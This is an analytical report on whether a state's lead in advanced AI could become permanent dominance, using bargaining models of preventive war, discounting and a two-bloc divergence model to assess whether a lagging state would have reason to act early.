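# Would AI dominance be permanent, and does that justify acting early to prevent it?

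## The now-or-never argument and the ideas behind it

In the now-or-never argument, a state that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI) expects the state ahead of it to gain permanent dominance, and concludes that it must stop that rival soon or not at all. Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the state ahead and China as the state behind. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the logic would be the same if China were ahead of the United States, or if Russia were the state behind. In this report, the leader is the state or bloc that is ahead in advanced AI, and the follower is the one behind it.

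The fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can, and superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. AGI might lead to ASI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. How soon this could happen is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived, while ASI is still only a theoretical possibility.

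### The argument in steps

1. **Lead.** The rival will gain a large lead in advanced AI.
2. **Dominance.** That lead will become dominance over other states, the follower included.
3. **Permanence.** The dominance will not end.
4. **Window.** The follower can stop the rival now but will not be able to later.
5. **Conclusion.** Therefore the follower should act now.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow as it stands. A follower could accept all four premises and still hold back, because the attack would probably fail or do more harm than subordination. How much permanence affects that comparison can be worked out formally, and depends on the odds of success, the yearly chance that dominance ends and the weight the follower gives to the future.

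The premises also rest on different kinds of evidence, and a reader could find one convincing and the next weak. Lead is a claim about the economics of AI research. Either an early advantage widens by itself, or imitation, trade, theft and independent discovery (together, *diffusion*) keep reducing it. The size of the gap in capability is important, and talk of a race tends to obscure this. As Delaney notes, there is no discrete threshold that one side could win by crossing a week early. A follower that stays nearly level is unlikely to lose its standing. The gap is modest for now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, puts US frontier systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but it forecasts that an advantage in computing power will compound into a durable lead.

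Whether a lead in AI would bring dominance depends on what the leader could do with it. Some of the evidence is military and concerns whether much better AI would let a leader find the submarines and mobile launchers that give a nuclear-armed follower its *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Other evidence concerns industrial growth. Dominance also comes in degrees. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the monopolist's mercy. Under subnuclear dominance, a nuclear-armed follower would keep its deterrent and presumably much of its independence, so the now-or-never argument applies fully only to a strategic monopoly.

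The evidence on Permanence has to be indirect, since nobody has ever observed a dominance that could not end. The case for it rests on ways a leader might hold its position for good, such as automated surveillance or a forced halt to everyone else's AI programmes. The case against it rests on the forces that erode a technological lead and on how earlier dominant powers lost their position.

Window is a claim about timing and practicality, and history offers cases of governments that believed their time was running out, along with what followed. The meaning of "stop" is also somewhat unclear. Delaney counts a sabotage campaign against American AI as a success if it causes a delay of at least six months, which is some way short of stopping anyone. A follower that acted on the argument once could be in the same position a year later, with a rival that now expected another attack.

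### Who makes it, and who doubts it

Donald Trump has made a short version of this argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (*New York Times*, September 2026, quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert statements to describe a fuller version, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect automated AI research to make a small lead insurmountable, and expect that lead to yield weapons that can easily neutralise opponents. They think the winner could then shut down every other AI programme and cement its position. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents."

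The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to the summary in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he contends that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is closer to Aschenbrenner and thinks a large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals. All three are making predictions about weapons and countermeasures that nobody has built, so a confident verdict either way would be premature. Their disagreement is about Dominance, not about whether it would be permanent. Aschenbrenner's sentence and Trump's slogan would both be true of an advantage that lasted five years.

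The follower can be dangerous even without being certain that the leader's advantage would be decisive. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is "not at all clear" that an AI lead could ever be decisive, but they still worry that a government that perceived such a threat might take extreme measures. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose deterring bids for dominance through mutual threats of sabotage, warn that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes".

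The leader also has reasons to act quickly, which are easy to confuse with the follower's. Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies have a window in which they could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that the window may not stay open for long. It asks for tighter export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It does not propose an attack. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because, it says, the contest has no finish line. Accepting that view means giving up much of the now-or-never argument, since whoever loses in a given year can still catch up later.

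### Prevention, power shifts and promises

The argument draws on a few ideas from the study of war, and one example illustrates most of them. Two farms share a well, far from any court or police, and each draws half the water. Ada, on one farm, has ordered a powerful pump that will arrive in the spring, but Ben, on the other farm, can't afford one.

*Preventive action* is sabotage, attack or war meant to stop a future shift in power. Ben takes preventive action if he wrecks the cart that is bringing the pump, even though Ada has not threatened him. *Preemption* is striking first because you think an attack is imminent, as when Ben sees Ada coming up the path at night with an axe and hits her. Writers on AI often confuse the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, calls a war in the run-up to superintelligence "pre-emptive", though by these definitions it would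 be preventive.

The difference between preemption and prevention matters here because the leader may never attack anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country with a lead in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without aggression or breaking any international norm. A follower in that world would have no attack to preempt, so any force it used would have to be preventive, against a rival that had only grown its economy.

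The pump causes a *power shift*, a change in what each side could win by fighting and so in what each can demand in peace. Ada does not have to drain the well to get more water. Once Ben knows that she could take nine tenths, he will probably agree when she asks for two thirds.

Why don't they make a deal in January? Fighting destroys things, so in principle there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to it. If one country has an 80% chance of beating another, both do better by dividing whatever is in dispute roughly 80/20 instead of fighting. In his 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon asks why wars happen anyway. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*: a rising state cannot credibly promise today that it will not use its greater power tomorrow. Ada can sincerely offer Ben half the water for ever, but nothing will hold her to it in the spring, so Ben may still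 reach for the cart even if he knows she means it.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why an AI leader's promise would be especially hard to believe. The first is the scale of the power shift. A penalty that seems heavy now, such as losing a large sum of money or a good reputation, could seem trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer and less subject to outside pressure. The second, which they call a "type shift", is that the leader's intentions may change. Governments are replaced, and officials who have no wish to dominate anyone may come to want dominance once they could achieve it.

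The power shift might end in a *decisive strategic advantage*. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), uses this term for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the actor that holds them, as quoted by Forethought. His wording leaves open how long the domination would last. Patell and Guest's definition also requires that the holder can sustain its position "indefinitely". The two definitions are easy to confuse, and anyone who shows that a lead would be decisive in Bostrom's sense and then reasons with Patell and Guest's definition has assumed Permanence without arguing for it. Even an actor with a decisive advantage might suffer significant losses in using it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage with which the United States would almost certainly get its way from one with which it would do so with negligible losses,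 and thinks that disempowering China might not be worth the losses even to a state that could do it.

*Lock-in* means a state of affairs that, once established, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. Ada achieves it if she uses her good harvests to buy every other spring in the valley and ties the land to her heirs. The things that make a country dominant may be quite different from those that keep it dominant. For example, Forethought argues in its discussion of space that seizing the solar system's resources could let a country lock in dominance it already had, but would not make it dominant in the first place unless the race for them was winner-takes-all.

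### Two meanings of "no later chance"

Both Permanence and Window have a "never" in them, and the phrase "no later chance" covers both. They are different claims.

No later chance to *stop* the leader means that after some date the follower's sabotage or attack would fail, say because the data centres are underground by then or the leader's defences are too good. No later chance to *recover* means that a follower under the leader's dominance can never get out by any route. This is a far stronger claim, because the follower might catch up in AI, steal what it needs, or find an advantage in some other field, or the leader might decay from within. A follower could lose its chance to stop the leader and still recover, just as Ben can miss the cart and still buy his own pump in three years.

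| | The follower could recover later | The follower could never recover |
|---|---|---|
| **It could still stop the leader later** | Waiting costs little | Waiting is safe up to a deadline |
| **It could no longer stop the leader** | Missing the window costs a period of subordination | The full now-or-never case |

Only the bottom right-hand case supports the argument as stated. If the window closes in two years and the dominance that follows lasts fifteen, the follower that held back loses fifteen years of independence. That is a serious loss, and some governments might fight to avoid it, but it is finite, so they can weigh it against the losses from a war. Even good evidence that the window is closing would not show that the loss would be infinite.

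The prospect of recovery also takes some pressure off the commitment problem. Patell and Guest observe that adversaries may expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they will catch up or gain some other strategic advantage. In that case a promise of restraint need not hold for ever. It has to hold until the situation changes, which is a much easier thing to believe. (Delaney describes a more optimistic follower, which trusts itself to copy the leader so quickly that no large gap ever opens. Such a follower rejects Lead and has no dominance to recover from.)

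Losing the first kind of chance could lead to losing the second in one way. If the leader uses its advantage to shut down all other AI programmes, as the dominance doctrine has it, the follower loses its best way to recover. But the leader would have to choose this policy, enforce it and keep enforcing it through every change of government. Amadori and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the winner of an AI race could even stay internally stable.

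### Abundance and the follower's share

Eric Drexler argued, roughly, in a 2018 talk and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that AI could make everyone so rich that rivals would have little left to fight over. Suppose that two rivals hold equal resources and that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to a state. If total resources grow by half, an equal split gives each side about 0.6 of a doubling, while a 90% share gives the winner about 1.4, more than twice as much. If they grow a thousandfold, an equal split is worth about ten doublings and a 90% share not quite eleven, and few would risk a war for the difference. This is a rather good explanation of why a leader might be generous, but it doesn't address the follower's fear, because the calculation assumes that each side keeps what it gets. A follower that expects permanent subordination would expect to keep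 its share only as long as the leader allowed, and a promise of a larger share is no easier to enforce. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", and he relies on the claim that states can be secure against each other even when their resources are very unequal, which he leaves for further investigation. If that claim is true, the now-or-never argument fails at Dominance, whether or not anyone gets richer.

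## How permanence and closing windows change the value of acting early

Ada's pump will arrive in the spring, and Ben has to decide in January whether to wreck the cart bringing it. Whether he has good reason to depends on his chances of winning a fight now and in the spring, how much damage a fight would do to them both, and how long the pump would keep Ada ahead. Political scientists have put these quantities into a small bargaining model, which makes it fairly easy to see what Permanence adds to the now-or-never argument. The figures in the examples below are illustrations chosen to be easy to follow, and nobody has measured these quantities for a contest over AI.

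### Why a declining state might fight

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes set out the simplest version of the model, which covers two years. Each year the farms divide that year's water, which is worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all the water from then on. Ben would win a fight with probability pH this year (H for high) and pL next year (L for low). A fight lowers Ada's total payoff by cA and Ben's by cB.

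If Ben fights this year, he can expect two years' water times his chance of winning, minus his costs, or 2pH − cB. If he keeps the peace, the most that Ada can give him this year is all the water, which is worth 1. Next year she will be strong, and by fighting she could expect 1 − pL − cA. She won't settle for less than that, so the most Ben can hope to keep next year is pL + cA. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + pL + cA to him, and he fights if 2pH − cB is larger. Rearranging gives the condition for preventive war:

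**2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1**

The left side is the share of this year's water that would be just enough to keep Ben from fighting, so war comes when he would need more water than there is. Suppose he has an even chance of winning now (pH = 0.5) and one chance in ten next year (pL = 0.1), and a fight would cost the two farms 0.2 in total. The left side is then 0.7, so Ada can buy Ben off with 70% of this year's water, even though he is about to become much weaker. In this model, an evenly matched follower would never fight over a single year of dominance, however complete, because the left side starts at 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the other terms only reduce it.

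Ben fears the bad peace he will have to accept next year, not an attack by Ada, which never occurs in the derivation. Slantchev stresses this, and so does Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, where he writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. Fearon thinks the war aimed to prevent Iraq from gaining that bargaining power.

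If the United States led in AI, American officials could truthfully say that they had no plans to attack China, and Chinese officials could believe them but still worry about what China would have to concede in peacetime. Evidence that American leaders are decent people wouldn't do much to ease that worry either. In Fearon's model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid a war. The problem comes from the leading state's new position, in which even a moderate government would ask for more because it could get more.

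Fearon adds that the follower has a commitment problem of its own. If Ben could commit now to fighting next year over any demand for more than half the water, Ada's pump would not improve her bargaining position and he could leave the cart alone. He can't, because next year he will prefer to give in rather than fight and lose.

### What a longer lead adds

Now suppose that Ada's advantage will last T years after this one instead of a single year. By the same reasoning, Ben fights if

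**(1 + T)pH − T·pL − (cA + cB) > 1**

With the earlier numbers, the left side is 0.7 at T = 1, so there is no war, but 1.1 at T = 2, so there is. The pump, the odds and the costs are the same in both cases, but at T = 2 Ben stands to lose out for two years instead of one. Ada can still compensate him only with this year's water, because nothing holds her to promises about later years. Each extra year of dominance adds pH − pL, here 0.4, to what she must give him to keep the peace, and eventually that is more than she can give.

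The condition also gives the shortest period of dominance that would make fighting worthwhile. T must be greater than (1 − pH + cA + cB) / (pH − pL). With pH at 0.5 throughout, the minimum values of T are as follows.

| Ben's chance of winning after the shift | Shortest dominance worth fighting over, if a war costs 0.2 in total | The same, if a war costs 5 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 years | 14 years |
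| 0.3 | 4 years | 28 years |
| 0.4 | 8 years | 56 years |
| 0.5 (no shift) | never | never |

The bottom row shows that permanence has no effect unless the follower's power falls, because duration only multiplies that loss. In his 2025 chapter for Perry World House, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to produce the sudden military leap that would make pL collapse. Destroying all of another country's nuclear weapons at once would require an enormous number of things to go right in a one-off operation that nobody could test beforehand. A follower without AGI would also have many ways to respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its attack routes at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities in case missile defences became too good.

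In the formula, though, a second strike probably belongs under costs, not under the odds of victory. A nuclear-armed follower might lose any war with a leader that had much better AI, but it could still make cA, the leader's cost of fighting, extremely high, and in the two-year version the follower's share in the bad peace is pL + cA. If dominance lasts ten years and pL is 0.1, Ben fights only if the total cost of war is below 3.5 years' water. If the cost to Ada alone is 9 or more, she has nothing to gain from a war, so her threat to start one isn't credible. A follower could therefore be far weaker than the leader for a very long time without having to accept very bad terms, as long as its deterrent works and the leader believes it might be used.

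The second and third rows seem less plausible, because they imply that quite a small loss of power justifies a war if the loss lasts long enough. States grow and decline relative to one another all the time, usually without a preventive war. Fearon himself says that the preventive motive was probably not enough on its own to cause the First World War, and he thinks the same is probably true in other cases.

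Several simplifications push the model in this direction. It has two states that agree about the odds, and a shift in power that is certain and comes all at once. Ada can't give Ben more than one year's water in advance, or anything lasting, such as a share in the pump. Fearon notes that a rising state could have reason to hand over some of the sources of its strength to avoid an attack. Both sides value a year's water equally whether it comes now or in fifty years. The model also assumes that if Ben wins, his win is permanent. This last assumption especially favours preventive action, because a few successful acts of sabotage against data centres would not give China control of the United States' share of anything.

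### When the damage lasts as long as the dominance

Fearon's own version of the model runs forever and includes a discount factor, δ, the weight a decision-maker gives to next year relative to this year. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p1 to p2 and stays there, the declining state attacks when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)². With the same odds as before, Ada's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If δ is 0.97, the left side is about 0.37. The right side is less than 0.003 even if Ben lost three years' water in a war, so Ben would attack.

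In this version, the harm Ben expects from a war hardly affects whether he fights now. Ada sets the terms, and because she knows Ben would hate to fight, she demands extra water. His dislike of war therefore makes giving in later worse for him by about as much as it makes fighting now worse. The exception is a war so ruinous that Ada could already take all the water without fighting. She then has nothing extra to demand, so any further increase in the harm from war does deter Ben. Whether that harm restrains a follower facing permanent dominance thus depends partly on who has the upper hand in later negotiations, which is hard to know in advance.

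*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) instead assumes that a war destroys a fixed fraction, d, of everything the two sides would otherwise have had in every later year. If both sides are very patient and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining state is sure to prefer fighting when Δ(1 − d) > d. With Δ at 0.4, Ben fights if a war would destroy less than about 29% of the water in every later year, and making Ada's dominance last longer would not raise that threshold.

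The two models disagree because in Fearon's the damage from war happens once, while in Powell's it lasts as long as the dominance does. Which model is more realistic depends on the kind of preventive action. Hacking into a data centre does one-off damage, but a nuclear war could leave a country poorer and less populated for generations. Anyone who argues that permanent subordination outweighs any temporary loss assumes the war's damage would be temporary, and in the worst cases it might not be.

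How fast power shifts also matters. According to Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left to divide after each side had taken what it could secure by force. Because fighting is wasteful, there is always some surplus, so bargaining can survive a small shift. A rapid intelligence explosion might shift power by more than the surplus.

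In related work that Powell discusses, Fearon models states that bargain over sources of power, such as a strip of territory. Concessions don't lead to war in this model as long as a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, even though you might expect each one to weaken the state that made it and invite another demand. War becomes possible when a small concession changes the odds sharply, for example because the strip contains the only mountain pass. A shipment of AI chips seems more like an ordinary strip of land. A concession that allowed a rival to start an intelligence explosion might be more like the pass, but it is unclear whether AI development has any point like that.

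### How duration scales the loss

The bargaining models treat dominance as lasting either a known number of years or forever. A follower would probably not know the number. It might instead think that the leader's dominance had some chance of ending each year, through imitation, decline or luck. This yearly chance is the reversal rate, r, and permanence means that r is zero.

Suppose that dominance costs the follower the same amount every year. Next year's loss counts for δ as much as this year's, and the follower suffers it only if the dominance has survived, which has probability 1 − r. So next year's loss is worth δ(1 − r) of this year's, the year after that δ(1 − r) squared, and so on. The whole series adds up to the yearly loss multiplied by

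**1 / (1 − δ(1 − r))**

| Discount factor | Permanent (r = 0) | r = 0.01 (100 years on average) | r = 0.05 (20 years on average) | r = 0.2 (5 years on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| δ = 0.97 | 33.3 | 25.2 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| δ = 0.90 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

With a discount factor of δ = 0.97, permanent dominance is about two and a half times as bad as dominance that lasts 20 years on average, and more than seven times as bad as dominance that lasts five. At δ = 0.90, it is only about one and a half times as bad as the 20-year case, because a decision-maker that impatient hardly cares what happens after 20 years. Permanence therefore matters most to patient decision-makers, and the follower's patience may matter as much as the facts about AI.

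It is not obvious how patient governments are. A party that expects to rule for a century and sees itself as the guardian of a civilisation may have a δ near 1. A leader who will leave office in four years, or who might fall in a coup, may care mainly about what happens before then. Belief in other dangers from AI should also lower δ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk increases. If you think there is a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, regardless of who is ahead, you have less reason to worry about who will be dominant in 2090.

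None of the entries in the table is infinite. A permanent loss is infinite only if δ is exactly 1, so that the decision-maker cares about the year 3000 as much as about next year. Some philosophers would say we should care about both equally. But then any permanent damage from a preventive war would be infinite too, so the follower would be comparing two infinities.

When the follower is uncertain about r, even a small chance of permanence can substantially raise the value of acting early. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to permanent dominance and a 90% chance to dominance that lasts five years on average. At δ = 0.97 its multiplier is 0.1 × 33.3 + 0.9 × 4.5, or about 7.4, which is roughly two thirds higher than if it had ruled permanence out. So even if a sceptic shows that an AI lead would probably erode, the follower still has a substantially stronger reason to act than if it were sure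 the lead would erode, though a much weaker reason than if it were sure of permanence.

Duration can also matter even if the follower could always protect itself. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if maintaining its deterrent would cost more in the long run than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. If a follower expected to spend an extra 1% of its income every year, forever, to keep its missiles safe from a leader with better AI, the same multiplier would make the total burden about a third of one year's income at δ = 0.97. In the Perry World House chapter, Fearon also expects that if AGI weakened states' deterrents, they would enter a costly and risky arms race to restore them. A third of a year's income is a large burden, but it is probably less than the cost of a war between great powers.

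A high reversal rate reduces the follower's motive for preventive action, but it could give the leader one. A leader that expects to lose its position in ten years is itself a declining state, so the bargaining model applies to it and whichever state is catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Using a framework of variables and three scenarios, they judge preventive war to be unlikely overall, but think that a state which alone had AGI would be more likely to start one, to keep others from getting it, than a state that feared being left behind.

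A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops advanced AI first. Those are roughly the circumstances in which pH − pL and T are both large. Leaders would be acting on expectations, so a mistaken forecast of permanence could lead to an attack as easily as a correct one.

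### The option of waiting a year

So far Ben has had to choose between fighting in January and never fighting, as the phrase "now or never" suggests. A real government could usually wait, watch what its rival did, and decide next year. Economists have studied this option mostly for investments. If a step is expensive and hard to reverse, and you expect to learn more soon about whether it is a good idea, waiting can be better even when the step looks worthwhile today.

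Tan applies this theory, known as real options, to the race for AGI. More uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable, and Tan cites an earlier model by Weeds in which two rivals with an uncertain technology both hold back because neither wants to set off a race. But in a winner-take-all race, waiting loses most of its value. Tan finds that the racers may deploy AGI even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them. A bigger potential catastrophe doesn't stop them, because each would suffer it no matter which of them caused it.

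Tan's racers are deciding when to deploy their own AI, and part of the result would not apply to sabotage or war. The catastrophe drops out of a racer's decision because a racer that waits is still exposed to it, whereas a follower suffers the losses from an attack only if the attack happens. The model also gives the second state to reach AGI a payoff of approximately zero, which amounts to assuming both Dominance and Permanence. A follower that expected to recover after ten years would get something from coming second, so waiting would be worth more to it than in Tan's model.

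The follower's own decision also depends on P, the chance that the threat is real; L, the loss if the follower does nothing about a real threat; and C, the cost of acting. The chance that action succeeds is q0 now and q1 a year from now, by which time the follower will know whether the threat is real. We ignore discounting over the year.

Acting now prevents an expected loss of P·q0·L and costs C for certain. Waiting means that the follower acts only if the threat turns out to be real, so it prevents P·q1·L and costs only P·C. If a later strike would still be worthwhile (that is, if q1·L is greater than C), acting now is better only when

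**P·L·(q0 − q1) > C·(1 − P)**

The left side is what the follower loses by waiting while its window to act narrows slightly, and the right side is what it gains by not attacking a rival that would never have dominated it.

Let P be 0.3, C be 20, q0 be 0.7 and q1 be 0.5, so that the odds of success fall sharply over the year. Waiting is then better unless L exceeds about 233. A follower that compared acting now only with never acting would act once L exceeded about 95. For any loss between 95 and 233, it would therefore attack when waiting would have been better, with a 70% chance that the threat did not exist.

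We can use the duration multiplier to estimate when the loss from dominance would exceed 233, the threshold for acting at once. Suppose that the follower loses 10 for each year of subordination, half of what it would lose by acting, and that δ is 0.97. Permanent dominance would be a loss of 333, so the follower should act at once. Dominance that lasted 20 years on average would be a loss of 127, so the follower should wait and see. The loss reaches 233 at a reversal rate of about 1.3% a year, when dominance lasts 75 years on average. With δ at 0.90, even permanent dominance would be a loss of only 100, so the follower should wait.

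Permanence creates urgency only when the window is also closing. If q1 equals q0, the left side of the condition is zero and waiting is better at any L. A follower that faced permanent subordination, but could stop it just as easily next year, would have no reason to risk being wrong this year. In the example with permanent dominance, acting now is better only if the chance of success falls by more than 14 percentage points over the year. If the dominance would last 20 years on average, the chance has to fall by about 37 points.

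People who argue that an AI lead would be permanent have made only part of the case for acting this year. They also need to show that the follower's chances are getting worse quickly. That could be true, but the follower's chances could also be improving as its own hackers and AI get better.

The formula assumes that the follower would learn everything in a year of waiting. If it learned nothing, waiting would only lower its chances, and any closing of the window would favour acting now, provided that acting was worthwhile at all. Patell and Guest list several things that an adversary of the United States might be unsure about: whether AI could yield a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. A follower that gave each of these a two-in-three chance, given the earlier ones, would put P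 at about 0.3. It could learn quite a lot about the first two by watching AI progress for a year, but it might learn very little about the third. Fearon's argument about the bad peace suggests that the third matters less than it seems to, since a leader could use its advantage to extract concessions without threatening anybody's survival.

The leader has some influence over this. If it hides its progress, the follower learns less by waiting and has more reason to act on what it suspects. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter for Perry World House, argues that most of the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. In the formula, transparency makes waiting more worthwhile, but speed could make it less so if q1 falls faster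 than the follower can learn.

### What a delay is worth

The calculation about waiting assumes that a successful attack is final, so the follower never suffers the loss L. The bargaining models similarly assume that the winner of the war keeps everything. But it is hard to see how sabotage could permanently stop a large country from developing AI. Its engineers would still have their knowledge and it could build new data centres, so the follower would only gain a delay.

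Suppose an attack sets the leader back three years, but permanent dominance then arrives anyway. At δ = 0.97, the delayed loss is worth 0.97³, or about 91%, of what it would have been, so the attack saves the follower about 9% of the permanent loss. A six-month delay, which Delaney counts as a success for sabotage, would save about 1.5%.

Delaying dominance by three years gives the follower three more years of independence, which are worth slightly less than three times the yearly loss after discounting. Those years are worth the same whether the dominance that follows lasts a thousand years or forever. Permanence therefore doesn't make a delay more valuable, even though it greatly increases how much the follower stands to lose.

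In the earlier example, where each year of subordination costs 10 and acting costs 20, a three-year delay is worth about 29. If an attack has a 70% chance of success, a follower that was completely certain of the threat would expect to save 20.4 by attacking, barely more than the cost of 20. If the probability of the threat were P = 0.3, it would expect to save only about 6 and should not attack. Attacking again every three years wouldn't solve this, because each attack would cost another 20 and the leader would presumably get better at protecting itself.

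Impatient decision-makers should value delay more than patient ones, even though they care least about permanence. At δ = 0.90, a three-year delay saves 27% of the permanent loss. A patient government that dreads permanent subordination gains the least from postponing it, relative to the loss it fears.

Delay is worth much more if the follower can use the time. Suppose there is some chance that during the three years it catches up in AI or builds a deterrent that the leader can't overcome, so that the dominance never happens. A one-in-ten chance roughly doubles the value of the delay, from 9% to 18% of the permanent loss, and a one-in-four chance raises it to about 32%. Much of the value of a good delay therefore comes from what the follower does with it, and a government considering sabotage would need a fairly convincing plan for the years it gained. It would also have to consider what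 the leader would do in the meantime, including possible retaliation against the follower's own data centres.

A follower that does have such a plan may have undermined its own argument. If it could catch up within three years when given the chance, it could perhaps also catch up, more slowly, after the leader had pulled ahead. In that case r is well above zero and the dominance would not be permanent. The follower can claim both that its plan would work and that the dominance would be permanent only if the leader's position prevents it from catching up, either because the lead grows faster than anyone can close it or because the leader uses its power to hold others back.

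## How an early AI lead could widen by itself

If Ada's pump doubles her harvest and she keeps spending the proceeds on more pumps, Ben will fall further behind every year, even if he works harder than she does. She may have four pumps by the time he has saved enough for one.

Technological leads have usually shrunk, because followers copy, trade and invest until they catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when an AI lead would grow instead. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early AI lead widens by itself and the follower cannot restore balance on relevant timescales.

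### A model of two blocs

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks five gaps between them. Δx is the gap in technology, or how good each bloc's AI is. Δz is the gap in deployment, or how much work each economy gets out of AI. Δh is the gap in AI hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply. Δκ is the gap in all other capital per person, and Δy is the gap in income per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about 100 times as much.

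Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

**Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz**

**Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)**

**Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh**

| Symbol | Meaning | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (below 0) or feeds itself (above 0) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
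| β | How much a lead in deployment speeds up technology, through learning by doing | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
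| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a human one, which enters through z | 1 to 16 |

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its data centres can support. Hardware is then *binding*, and Δh replaces Δz in the first equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it actually runs.

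The income gap is Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), again with Δh in place of Δz if hardware is the binding constraint. If capital adjusts fast, investors immediately build the factories that better technology makes worthwhile, so Δy = Δx + Δz. If it adjusts slowly, Δκ moves towards Δy at the rate capital wears out, 7% to 12% a year. Slow adjustment delays the divergence in income but can't prevent it if technology and deployment are already diverging.

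The equations describe a feedback loop. Better technology makes AI worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for hardware to run still more AI. Imitation and competition counteract this by shrinking each gap towards zero. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

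### Three ways for a lead to run away

An early lead could widen most directly through an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that λx is above zero. Better AI then speeds up the leader's research enough to widen its lead faster than diffusion narrows it. At λx = 0.1, the technology gap (in logs) would grow by about 10% a year without any contribution from the rest of the economy.

A deployment flywheel can work even if λx is negative. Suppose that hardware is plentiful. The technology gap pushes the deployment gap up by ρΔx a year, while imitation pulls it down in proportion to its size, so it settles at Δx times ρ divided by the size of λz. It then adds β times its own size back to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if this addition is larger than what imitation removes, which is the case when

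**βρ > λxλz**

If hardware is binding, better AI doesn't let the leader deploy more until it has built more data centres, which it pays for out of its extra income. Divergence then has to come through hardware reinvestment. By the same reasoning, with fast capital, the hardware gap settles at μ/(−λh − μ) times the technology gap, and the lead grows when

**βμ > λx(λh + μ)**

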